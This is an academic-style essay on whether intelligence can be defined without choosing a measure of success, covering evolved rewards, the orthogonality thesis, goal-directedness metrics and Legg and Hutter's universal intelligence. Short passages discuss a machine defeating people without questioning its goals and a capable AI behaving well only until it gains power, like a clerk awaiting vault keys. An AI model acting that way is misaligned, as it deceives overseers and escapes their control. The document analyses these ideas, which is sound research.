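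The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. Suppose a manager tells a warehouse robot to keep the shelves full. The robot decides that a shelf is full enough at 90 per cent, because the last few boxes take the longest to fit. By this criterion it succeeds every night. The manager can still check whether 90 per cent was sensible, perhaps by counting the sales lost to empty spaces. Freeman is probably right that a capable system has to work out criteria like this, since its builder can't foresee every situation. But the robot's criterion is good only if it serves the manager's goal. Freeman also doesn't explain what prescribes the ultimate goal of a creature that nobody built.

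### Creatures that inherit their measures

Researchers have built simulated worlds in which nobody writes the creatures' own measures. A well-known early example comes from Ackley and Littman's *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). They reported few of the world's settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt it in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and published the code. The world is a grid of 100 by 100 cells containing plants, trees, walls and carnivores. The creatures can see up to four cells away in each of four directions. They lose energy by moving and gain it by eating, and they are safe from carnivores while in a tree. A creature dies when its energy or health reaches zero. A creature with enough energy can reproduce, and its offspring inherit its networks with some mutations.

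Each creature has two small neural networks. The action network chooses its moves, and the evaluation network takes what the creature senses and produces a single number for how good the situation is. After each move, the creature compares this number with the one from the step before. If the number has risen, the creature becomes more likely to make the same move in similar circumstances, and if it has fallen, less likely. The action network changes as the creature learns, but the evaluation network stays the same for life.

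So each creature has its own version of A. Suppose a mutation produces an evaluation network that gives a high number when a carnivore is near. The creature will learn to approach carnivores and get better at it with practice. It will do very well by its own measure, but the carnivores will kill it. Creatures with evaluation networks like this leave few offspring, so survival and reproduction determine which networks last. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each creature's objective as living as long as possible, but the learning rule uses only changes in the creature's own evaluation, not the length of its life.

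Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each of several types of creature. They stopped each trial when every creature had died or after 2,000 steps.

| Type of creature | Average length of trial (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learns and inherits | 1,075 |
| Learns only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Moves at random | 864 |
| Inherits only | 837 |

The creatures that both inherited their networks and learned lasted longest, but only about 60 steps longer than those that only learned. Those that inherited their networks but didn't learn did worse than creatures that moved at random. Evolution might have helped more in longer trials. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of if-then rules, average survival rose to 1,277 steps with inheritance and 1,149 without.

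The researchers chose the survival of the whole population as the measure for these comparisons. No creature's evaluation network uses that measure, and it can differ from what determines which networks spread. A network that made its owners breed quickly would spread at first, but their descendants might then eat all the plants and die out sooner.

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) give a general reason to expect inherited measures. Learning can make an animal's behaviour more adaptive only if the animal has some innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its reproduction. Pain is an example, because it makes an animal avoid many of the things that injure it. Batali and Grundy argue that these evaluations have to evolve along with the behaviour they evaluate.

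A creature might also change its measure during its life. In the simulations in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), creatures modified their own rewards as they learned, without anyone intervening. They gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to harm them. This comes closer to setting one's own A. But we can call the behaviour harmful and the change an improvement only because we judge both by whether the creatures survive.

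### When the best inner measure differs from the outer one

If an outer measure is going to judge a creature anyway, it might seem best to give the creature that same measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that this is not always true. They define the best reward function, r*, as

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here r is a reward function, the creature's inner measure of how good each state is, and h is the history of the creature's life when it learns from r. The fitness function F is the outer measure, which scores that history, and E is the average over the environments the creature might be in.

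In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a creature lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step it isn't hungry, and eating keeps hunger away for only one step. Water adds nothing to its fitness, but the creature can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

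Many of these functions led to higher fitness than any that rewarded only the absence of hunger. The best one gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04. All the functions that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but if the penalty was too large, the creature spent so much time avoiding thirst that it didn't eat often enough.

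The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside two boxes, and the creature had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the creature lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made it slightly less bad to be hungry when a box was half open. Creatures with this reward learned to open the boxes while they were empty, and were ready when the food arrived. Creatures rewarded only for eating had to start learning at step 10,000.

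The creatures in these experiments needed a reward that differed from fitness because they had to learn by trial and error. A creature that could work out all the consequences of its actions could aim directly at fitness and would know when to drink. The best inner measure therefore depends on the creature's limits as well as the outer measure.

We can't use the inner measures to judge which creature is doing best, though. A creature whose reward function gives 1 in every state would collect 75,000 points over its life, even if it never ate. The creature with the best reward function is hungry most of the time, so it loses points on most steps. If each creature were scored by its own reward function, the first would win easily. Singh and colleagues can call the first creature's reward function worse only because they compare both creatures by F, which they wrote themselves.

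### Reasoning about final ends

Unlike the creatures in these experiments, people can ask whether their measures are good ones. But it is harder to see how someone could choose intelligently what to pursue for its own sake than how she could choose a means, because if she picks it for the sake of something else, it looks like another means.

The philosopher David Schmidtz proposed a solution in "Choosing Ends" (1994). He pointed out that people can have the goal of acquiring goals, which he called a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery. For example, a student may want a career she can care about, and achieve this by coming to care about medicine. She then wants to heal patients for its own sake, not as a way of having a career she cares about. Medicine is now a final goal for her, even though she had a reason to choose it.

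In the regress, the wish for a career to care about is A₂. It gives her a reason to choose medicine over a job that would bore her. But we can ask where that wish came from, and she may simply have found that she had it. It also rules out very little. If she could come to care just as deeply about running a protection racket, the wish alone would give her no reason to prefer medicine.

Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), tries to do without a highest goal. Suppose a teacher wants to be both honest and kind, and a struggling pupil asks what she thinks of his essay. She can make her idea of kindness more specific, so that it means helping pupils to improve instead of pleasing them. The two goals then support each other, and she doesn't have to weigh them on a single scale. Richardson considers a change like this rational if it makes her goals more coherent as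 a whole. She can revise any goal in the light of the others, so none of them has to be the final measure.

But different sets of goals can be equally coherent. The teacher could instead have decided that honesty only forbids lying, and praised the one good paragraph. Two people who start with different goals might both reason perfectly and never agree. A father whose work conflicts with his family could also make his goals coherent by ceasing to care about his children. Richardson could reply that coherence requires goals to support each other, not merely to avoid conflict, and that the father has lost much of that support. But to decide whether he is better off with a few tightly connected goals or many loosely connected ones, we need a measure that scores sets of goals.

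### Intelligence without fixed goals

Goertzel's model starts with a system and an environment, and then requires a measure. In "Open-Ended Intelligence" (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas reject this setup. They argue that a general theory can't take the agent and its goals for granted, because intelligence is the process that forms them. They draw on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's account of how individuals come into being, and they generalise from the way a child's mind develops. A newborn has no predefined problems to solve. As she interacts with the world, she comes to distinguish herself from other things, and some of those things begin to matter to her. If her goals form together with her mind, no one had to choose A beforehand.

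Under this theory, it is hard to say that one of these processes is more intelligent than another, or that one has gone wrong. A tumour also organises itself, and it gets the surrounding tissue to supply it with blood vessels. Weinbaum and Veitas connect intelligence with coordination between the parts of a system. But if more coordination always means more intelligence, then coordination is A, and a well-organised lynch mob gets a high score. If it doesn't, we need another criterion for which kinds of coordination count. The theory may still be a good account of where agents and their goals come from, but explaining their origin doesn't establish which actions are appropriate.

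### Appropriateness as convention

Another approach is to deny that acting appropriately means maximising anything. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that people usually act by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this. The brain then completes a pattern it has learned from the surrounding culture, much as a language model continues a text. In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on a table. She will probably eat the apple, but if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. The theory predicts both choices without specifying how much she values apples or Bob's request.

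Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when a widely shared convention of approval and disapproval encourages it. People follow a convention because of precedent, and its content can be arbitrary, like driving on the left. Leibo and colleagues also treat rational choice as normative in this sense. Economists and managers learn to list their options and pick the one with the highest expected value, and their colleagues disapprove if they don't. Many other skilled people work differently. Expert Hadza bow makers in Tanzania make effective hunting bows without understanding some of the trade-offs in their design. When researchers asked about their choices, the bow makers often said that this was the Hadza way.

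This would stop the regress at a community's practices. If someone asks why a standard is good, the community also has conventions about what counts as a good answer, and those conventions don't need a further measure to justify them.

But conventions can be harmful, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. If acting appropriately means following convention, the first person to oppose a cruel custom acts inappropriately and therefore, by Winkless and Browning's definition, unintelligently. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which whole groups adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25 per cent. A reformer could therefore go from unintelligent to intelligent without doing anything new, because a few more people joined her. Leibo and colleagues could fairly reply that they are explaining human norms, not defining intelligence, but that doesn't help anyone who wants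 to use convention as A.

Convention also gives the least guidance when conditions are unpredictable, and those are the conditions the definition of intelligence is about. There may be no precedent to follow. Leibo and colleagues say that people sometimes deliberate in new situations and may struggle in unfamiliar ones. If two castaways try different ways of getting water on an island where nobody has lived, we can say which acted more appropriately without asking whether anyone would have approved.

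The claim that nothing is maximised concerns what happens inside the person who acts. An observer can still score each action 1 if it fits a convention and 0 if it doesn't, and that scoring is a version of A. The observer then has to decide whose convention to use, as with the Kpelle and Western ways of sorting.

### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

These proposals differ on whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that it doesn't. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), he proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" here means that the two can vary independently, like the axes of a graph. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental reasoning, the capacity to find means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only final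 goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal.

This fits Goertzel's definition, which measures how well a system maximises A, whatever A is. It also fits some of our ordinary judgements. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Most people would find his life strange, but few would deny that he is intelligent.

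Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that Bostrom and others rely on two senses of intelligence. The usual argument that AI threatens human existence begins with the premise that machines may become far more intelligent than people. Müller and Cannon think this premise concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A machine that could never ask whether counting sand was worthwhile would lack this ability. The argument's other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals already given. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

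Olle Häggström defended the usual argument in a reply to an early version of Müller and Cannon's paper. One answer to Müller and Cannon is that instrumental intelligence may be enough for the danger they discuss. A machine that plans, persuades and invents better than people do could defeat them without questioning its goals. Another is that reflecting on a goal doesn't guarantee changing it. A machine whose goal is to count sand might understand every argument against doing so and then work out which response would get the most sand counted.

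Müller and Cannon can still say that people do sometimes reflect on a goal and give it up. But people usually rely on other goals to reject one, as the teacher did when she changed her idea of kindness. The man who counts grass might give it up if he also wanted friends. If he wants nothing else, we have to explain what mistake he would be making by continuing. Someone who believes there are facts about which goals are worth pursuing can answer that he has missed one. Judging goals would then be a form of knowledge, which would be a good reason to include it in intelligence. Someone who doesn't believe in such facts would need a different reason for including it.

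Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the orthogonality thesis on practical grounds. A game of chess offers about 30 possible moves at each turn and lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. Nobody could examine them all, and the real world offers many more possibilities. An intelligent system has to ignore nearly everything except what is relevant, and Heylighen argues that values make this possible. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they reject a bad action before natural selection eliminates the animal. He thinks a system with one rigid goal and no other values would have far too many possibilities to consider, and so couldn't be very intelligent.

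He makes a similar point about large language models, which learn to continue texts that people have written. They pick up human values along with human knowledge, so he concludes that Bostrom's thesis doesn't apply to them. But this describes how people have built one kind of system, while the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The values a model learns also depend on its training texts. Leibo and colleagues note that a model trained only on material from 1950 would learn very different norms about authority and the roles of men and women.

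Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent system needs some way to decide what is relevant, but that doesn't determine its final goal. The man who counts grass needs to notice lawns, rain and mowers, and can ignore most other things. Chess programs have only one goal, winning, and they play extremely well without examining every sequence of moves because they can estimate which positions are promising. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts work for particular problems and don't easily carry over to others. But on his own account, natural selection produced our many flexible values by favouring whatever increased fitness. A single outer measure can therefore produce a creature with many inner ones. Singh and colleagues let the fitness function take any form, so a search like theirs could start from an outer measure that counted only paperclips, and the best inner reward might include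 curiosity about useful materials such as wire.

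## Trying to avoid the choice of a measure

Even a search that produces curiosity about wire has to start from a fitness function that somebody wrote. An observer who doesn't want to write one could judge each system by the measure on which it does best, average its scores over many measures, or assess how well it predicts instead of how appropriately it acts.

### The measure that suits the system best

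Goertzel's final definition of intelligence doesn't name an A. It is Definition 4.5 in *Intelligence and Mind*, the chapter of *Structure of Intelligence* that contains his model, and it considers every possible A and keeps the best result:

Intelligence of S = the maximum, over all A, of (intelligence of S with respect to A) × (difficulty of optimising A)

The first factor is the degree of intelligence from his model. The second, which he added to rule out a constant A, is the amount of computation needed to find the best response under A.

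Suppose a chess player's degree of intelligence is 0.3 with respect to winning and 0.6 with respect to teaching her daughter, and the difficulties of these aims are 50 and 40. Multiplying each degree by the difficulty gives 15 and 24, so her score is 24 if no other aim gives a higher product. The observer doesn't have to decide which aim she ought to have.

But "all A" includes measures that somebody has drawn up to fit what a system already does. For example, the system could be the water in a turbulent waterfall, and the environment could be the river above, the rocks and the wind. If each time step is long enough for new water to replace the old, the state of the fall depends only on the environment one step earlier. We can define an A that gives 1 to the exact arrangement of swirls and spray that the laws of fluid motion produce from that environment, and 0 to every other arrangement.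 The waterfall then scores 1 at every step in every environment, because we copied A from its behaviour. This A is also very hard to optimise, because a computer would have to work out the path of every swirl, and in turbulent water a tiny error at the top soon changes everything below. The waterfall is therefore extremely intelligent by Definition 4.5.

Measures can be tailored to people too, so the waterfall doesn't automatically score higher than they do. But if any system can get perfect accuracy with a tailored measure, its score under this definition depends mainly on how hard its behaviour is to compute.

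The difficulty factor doesn't even exclude a broken heater that never comes on. Suppose we read the digits of the room's temperature as one whole number, and A gives 1 if the heater is on when that number has an odd number of prime factors, or off when it doesn't. A heater that is wrongly off gets 0.9, and one that is wrongly on gets 0. The broken heater always gets at least 90 per cent of the maximum, and we can make the best response harder to find by adding digits. Goertzel could reply that we should count only the difficulty of reaching the accuracy the system actually reaches. This would deal with the heater, since anything can get 90 per cent by staying off, but it wouldn't lower the waterfall's score.

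He also can't exclude the waterfall by objecting that it doesn't work anything out, because his model treats the system and its environment as computers, whatever they consist of. The definition uses only their states and a set of patterns, C, which only limits which patterns count when we measure unpredictability. To exclude the waterfall, someone has to limit which measures the maximum covers.

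### Looking for a goal in behaviour

We could limit the choice to measures that help us predict the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for an agent's goals, represented as utility functions. In the paper's main example, a mouse at the centre of a grid observes whether some cheese is to its left or right, then moves one way or the other.

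To test whether the mouse is trying to get the cheese, they consider each possible rate of success and find the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then choose the rate that best predicts the mouse and measure how much better the prediction is than a guess. The measure is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is

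0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of possible goals, much as Goertzel takes the maximum over A. They recognise that with a large enough class of goals, any system that behaves predictably is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions, which is the problem the waterfall illustrates. They therefore let the observer choose target variables that exclude those actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The waterfall scores 0 if the target is the amount of water that reaches the pool, because the swirls don't affect that amount, but it may score higher if the target is the shape of the hollow that the water wears in the rock.

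Even in a restricted class of goals, the highest-scoring goal can be one that nobody intended. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent on a windy grid beside a cliff, with a goal region of one to four squares, and had it follow the best strategy for each region. As the region grew, the agent's score for its actual goal fell, because success at an easy goal is weak evidence that a system is aiming at it. But the highest score over all the goals in the class stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if only those were its goal.

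Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. Swapping the cheese for a different food could separate some of these goals, but each new test leaves further possibilities. They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. If an agent is goal-directed when it does as well as it can, the stone is goal-directed, because staying still is the best it can do. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the stone 0, because the stone can't affect whether it gets the cheese.

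Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score of this kind describes the fit between a system and the model an observer uses, not a property of the system alone. This seems right, but it doesn't make the score arbitrary. Once the observer has chosen the cheese as the target, the mouse's 80 per cent success rate in reaching it is a fact about the mouse.

Looking inside a system might reveal which of several goals it has. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and training another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is limited evidence that similar goals can take very different internal forms, because the networks were tiny and a better program might find the difference.

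Sutton's condition that a goal must help us understand the system also rules out the waterfall's tailored measure. We need to know exactly how the water moves before we can write the measure, so the measure can't help us predict that movement. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Sutton asks whether we can understand a system more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. The answer can differ between a resident, who relies on the thermostat to keep the rooms warm, and a repairer, who needs to think about its switch and wires.

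Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's goal, even if we prefer simple explanations. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. If the chess player loses to her daughter, she may have wanted to win and played badly, or she may have lost on purpose.

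Watching more games wouldn't settle this, because the result holds even if we know what she would do in every possible situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either. Once we have a description of everything she would do, we can add that she perfectly maximises a reward for doing exactly that, that she perfectly minimises the opposite reward, or that she wants nothing and just behaves this way. Each explanation is almost as short as the description itself, and a realistic account of her wants and mistakes may well be longer. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a similar ambiguity, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it.

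In everyday life we infer other people's goals by assuming that they plan roughly as we do. Without some such assumption, we can't tell a system's aims from its errors. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a good goal as AI systems become more capable, since a system with a different goal may find it useful to behave well. For example, a clerk who wants to rob a bank may act honestly until he gets the keys to the vault.

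Other researchers avoid the problem by stating the goal in advance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models on tasks such as building towers from blocks. It compares a model's result with what the model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance. Suppose random choices produce a tower 2 blocks high, the model's abilities would allow 10, and it builds 8. If the scale is linear, its score is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 by doing its best, so the score measures effort rather than intelligence. The experimenter also had to choose tall towers as the goal.

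*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's test of how firmly a system keeps to a goal when someone tries to redirect it. At the lowest level, the system only reacts and doesn't represent a goal. At the next, it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect. Persistence alone wouldn't exclude the waterfall, because water that meets a boulder goes round it and still reaches the pool. Requiring the system to represent its goal would exclude the waterfall, but then we have to look at more than behaviour.

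With all these methods, someone still has to choose which goals to consider and what counts as a mistake. For a biologist who wants to predict what a mouse will do, these choices are technical. She can compare how well different choices predict its movements, and she needn't think it good for the mouse to get the cheese. But she can learn from her research only what the mouse is aiming at, not whether to use that aim as A.

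### Averaging over every measure

An observer could score a system on every possible A and take the average, instead of looking for the right A. Suppose there are two situations and two actions, a and b, and A scores each action 0 or 1 in each situation. That makes four scores, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible measures. A policy assigns an action to each situation, and its score is the sum of the two results, so its maximum score is 2.

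Every policy averages exactly 1 across the 16 measures, because in each of the two situations 8 measures assign 1 to the action it takes and the other 8 assign 0. Weighting the measures equally therefore gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

We now double the weight of the four measures on which a scores 1 and b scores 0 in the first situation. The table groups the measures by their scores in that situation.

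| Score of a | Score of b | Number of measures | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The weights now add up to 20. The measures that reward a in the first situation have a total weight of 12, and those that reward b have a total weight of 8, so a averages 0.6 there and b averages 0.4. Either action still averages 0.5 in the second situation. A policy that starts with a therefore averages 1.1, and one that starts with b averages 0.9. The policies haven't changed, so the difference comes entirely from the weighting.

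If the 16 measures have equal weight, a system that learns from its results does no better on average than one that follows a fixed policy. Suppose a learner tries a in the first situation, repeats it in the second if it scores 1, and otherwise switches to b. It also averages 1. After a scores 1 in the first situation, 8 measures remain possible, and a scores 1 in the second situation on only 4 of them. A system that switches after a success and repeats a after a failure does just as well.

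Learning raises the average score only if we give more weight to measures with some regularity. On four of the 16 measures, each action gets the same score in both situations. If we double the weight of those four, the learner averages 1.05, a policy that always chooses *a* averages 1, and the contrarian averages 0.95. This ranking fits what most people mean by intelligence, but we got it by giving regular measures more weight.

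In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a much more general "no free lunch" theorem, which says that every method of searching for the best solution does equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a certain kind. In practice some methods are better than others, because the problems people want to solve aren't an even sample of all possible problems. But to justify a particular weighting this way, we have to specify whose problems count.

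### Giving simple environments more weight

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a weighting that is meant to apply to any agent, whatever its species or design. They measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, and μ is an environment. The environment sends the agent observations and rewards, so it includes the goal. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

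Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. Success in the simpler environment therefore counts as much as success in 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs. A chess computer that plays brilliantly but can do nothing else gets a low score, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and is only one environment. Legg and Hutter expect a higher score for a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

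They had to give some environments more weight than others, because there are infinitely many and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people who follow it. A candidate asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next number is 58. The examiner will mark 58 wrong even though it fits the series.

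Another of their examples shows how this differs from rewarding success in a single case. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whenever you answer "yes", he gives you the note. After twelve rounds, "yes" is the intelligent answer, but you don't know that he will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure to reward the reasoning that usually works, even though it fails here.

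In this formula, a complex environment can be very easy, because a long and complicated program can give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Goertzel's Definition 4.5 gives more credit for measures that are harder to optimise, while Legg and Hutter give less weight to environments that take longer to describe. A system that excels at one very complicated and difficult task could therefore do well by Goertzel's definition and badly by theirs.

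Limiting total reward also involves deciding how much early reward counts compared with later reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 per step from the start with one that averages 0.2 for 80 steps while it explores, and then earns 1. The first agent leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 steps, but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Instead of choosing a period or a discount rate, they require the total reward in each environment to be limited, so the importance of early success depends on the environment. The weights given to the environments then determine how much the overall measure favours patience.

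Legg and Hutter write that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria". But the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. They acknowledge that changing this machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

They have a partial defence, because a universal computer can imitate any other if it is first given a suitable program. Changing the machine therefore changes every environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But if that number is 20, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about a million. Suppose one environment rewards a and another rewards b. On one machine their programs are 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. On another machine the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights. If these were the only environments,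 an agent that always chose a would be four times as intelligent as one that always chose b under the first machine's weights, and a quarter as intelligent under the second's.

Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, Hutter helped prove that the difference can be large if nothing restricts the choice of machine.

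### How far the reference machine can change the ranking

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible universal intelligence when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it shows what counts as perfect under the measure.

Their proof uses the fact that we can take any acceptable weighting, multiply all its weights by 0.001, and give the remaining 0.999 to one environment of our choice. Every environment still has some weight, and a universal computer exists that produces the new weighting.

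The extra environment can be one in which AIXI's usual first action leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and every other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum. The original AIXI then ranks among the least intelligent agents by this measure, because it scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter also show that any policy a computer could carry out can score as close to the maximum as we like, given a suitable reference machine. They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives it no further reward once it does anything else. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, following the policy is very nearly the best an agent can do. This holds even if the policy is to do nothing at all.

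One reply is that nobody would choose a machine that has very short programs for a very odd environment, and that we could insist on a natural machine. This restriction is reasonable but difficult to state. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they imitate one another, but found that his method gave no answer. We could instead require that the machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. But the machine that makes an agent stick to one policy, unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the normal one. And, as Leike and Hutter point out, somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

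Another reply is to drop the weights and call one agent better only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The tern that was as safe as the barnacle and could travel as far as the gull ranked first on this basis. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can beat another in this way if we include every environment that a computer could simulate. If two agents would ever act differently, an environment can reward either one for its choice from then on and punish the other. So for any given rival, there is some environment in which an agent that does nothing does better.

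Choosing a reference machine is a technical decision in the sense that nobody has to approve of the goals it favours. An environment that rewards an agent for pressing a button that feeds a dog may take a program of the same length as one that rewards it for pressing a button that starves the dog, in which case both have the same weight. But the decision matters, because it can put any computable policy near the top of the ranking.

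### Stating how much each goal counts

Legg and Hutter combine the environment and the goal in a single μ, so the formula doesn't show how much each goal counts. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, separates them. He wanted a definition closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are fairly general but specialise in certain environments and goals. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formula as

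Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here Π is the agent's "pragmatic general intelligence", and g is a goal, a function that assigns rewards to histories. Each environment μ has weight ν(μ), and each goal g has weight γ(g, μ) in that environment. (This γ isn't a discount rate.) V is how well the agent can expect to do over a period T, and τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length and 0 otherwise. The sum covers all environments, goals and periods.

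Suppose there is only one environment, a remote village, and two goals, fetching water and composing tunes. Ada achieves 0.8 at fetching water and 0.1 at composing, while Ben achieves 0.3 and 0.9. If water has 90 per cent of the weight, Ada scores 0.73 and Ben 0.36. If the goals have equal weight, Ada scores 0.45 and Ben 0.60. They tie when water has about 62 per cent of the weight.

Giving every goal equal weight still involves a choice, because the result depends on how we list the goals. If we divide fetching water into fetching it from the river and fetching it from the well, water gets two-thirds of the weight, and Ada wins again. We could instead weight goals by how often the villagers pursue them. An anthropologist could measure that, but someone would have to decide whether to count hours, attempts or people, and justify using this village as the standard for a visitor. Designers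 of published tests make a similar decision when they weight the tasks.

Goertzel also defines an "efficient" version, which divides each result by the computing resources the agent uses, and a measure of breadth, which is higher when an agent's successes are spread more evenly over contexts. Both depend on the same two weightings. In the 2021 paper he no longer expects a single number to capture intelligence as a whole, and he treats intelligence as open-ended, somewhat as Weinbaum and Veitas do.

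The advantage of his formula is that its users have to state how much each goal counts. Whether choosing the weights is an ethical judgement depends on the reason for them. If the villagers want to know who will be useful on an expedition, they can base the weights on how much water and music the expedition will need, which is a technical matter once they have decided to go. If they give water more weight because they think keeping people alive is more worthwhile than entertaining them, they are making an ethical judgement, even if they arrive at the same 90 per cent.

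### Judging predictions instead of actions

Another response is to ask how accurately a system predicts instead of which actions are appropriate. If one person says that it will rain tomorrow and another says that it won't, we can wait and see who is right without wanting rain or knowing what either of them wants.

Chen sees several other advantages in prediction-based definitions. They help explain how a system achieves its goals, since an agent that can't predict the results of its actions is effectively acting at random. They also fit existing intelligence tests such as Raven's matrices, a common test in which the candidate has to work out which shape comes next in a pattern. And researchers can check predictions more easily than they can check how well a creature has adapted to its environment.

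However, even accuracy requires a scoring rule. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for rain on ten days. On nine days, the first gives a probability of 0.9 to what happens, but on the tenth only 0.01. The second gives it 0.6 every day. One standard rule adds up the squares of the gaps between these probabilities and 1. The first forecaster's total is 1.07 and the second's is 1.6, so the first is more accurate by this rule. Another standard rule adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The totals are then −5.55 and −5.11, and the second forecaster wins because a total closer to zero is better. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Both rules encourage forecasters to give their honest opinions, and we can't determine which rule to use by observing the weather.

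Chen notes a further difficulty in comparing people with machines. A farmer might say that this year's harvest will be better than the last, while a program predicts 135 per cent of last year's. If the harvest is 110 per cent, the farmer is right and the program is wrong by 25 percentage points, but the program's prediction was riskier.

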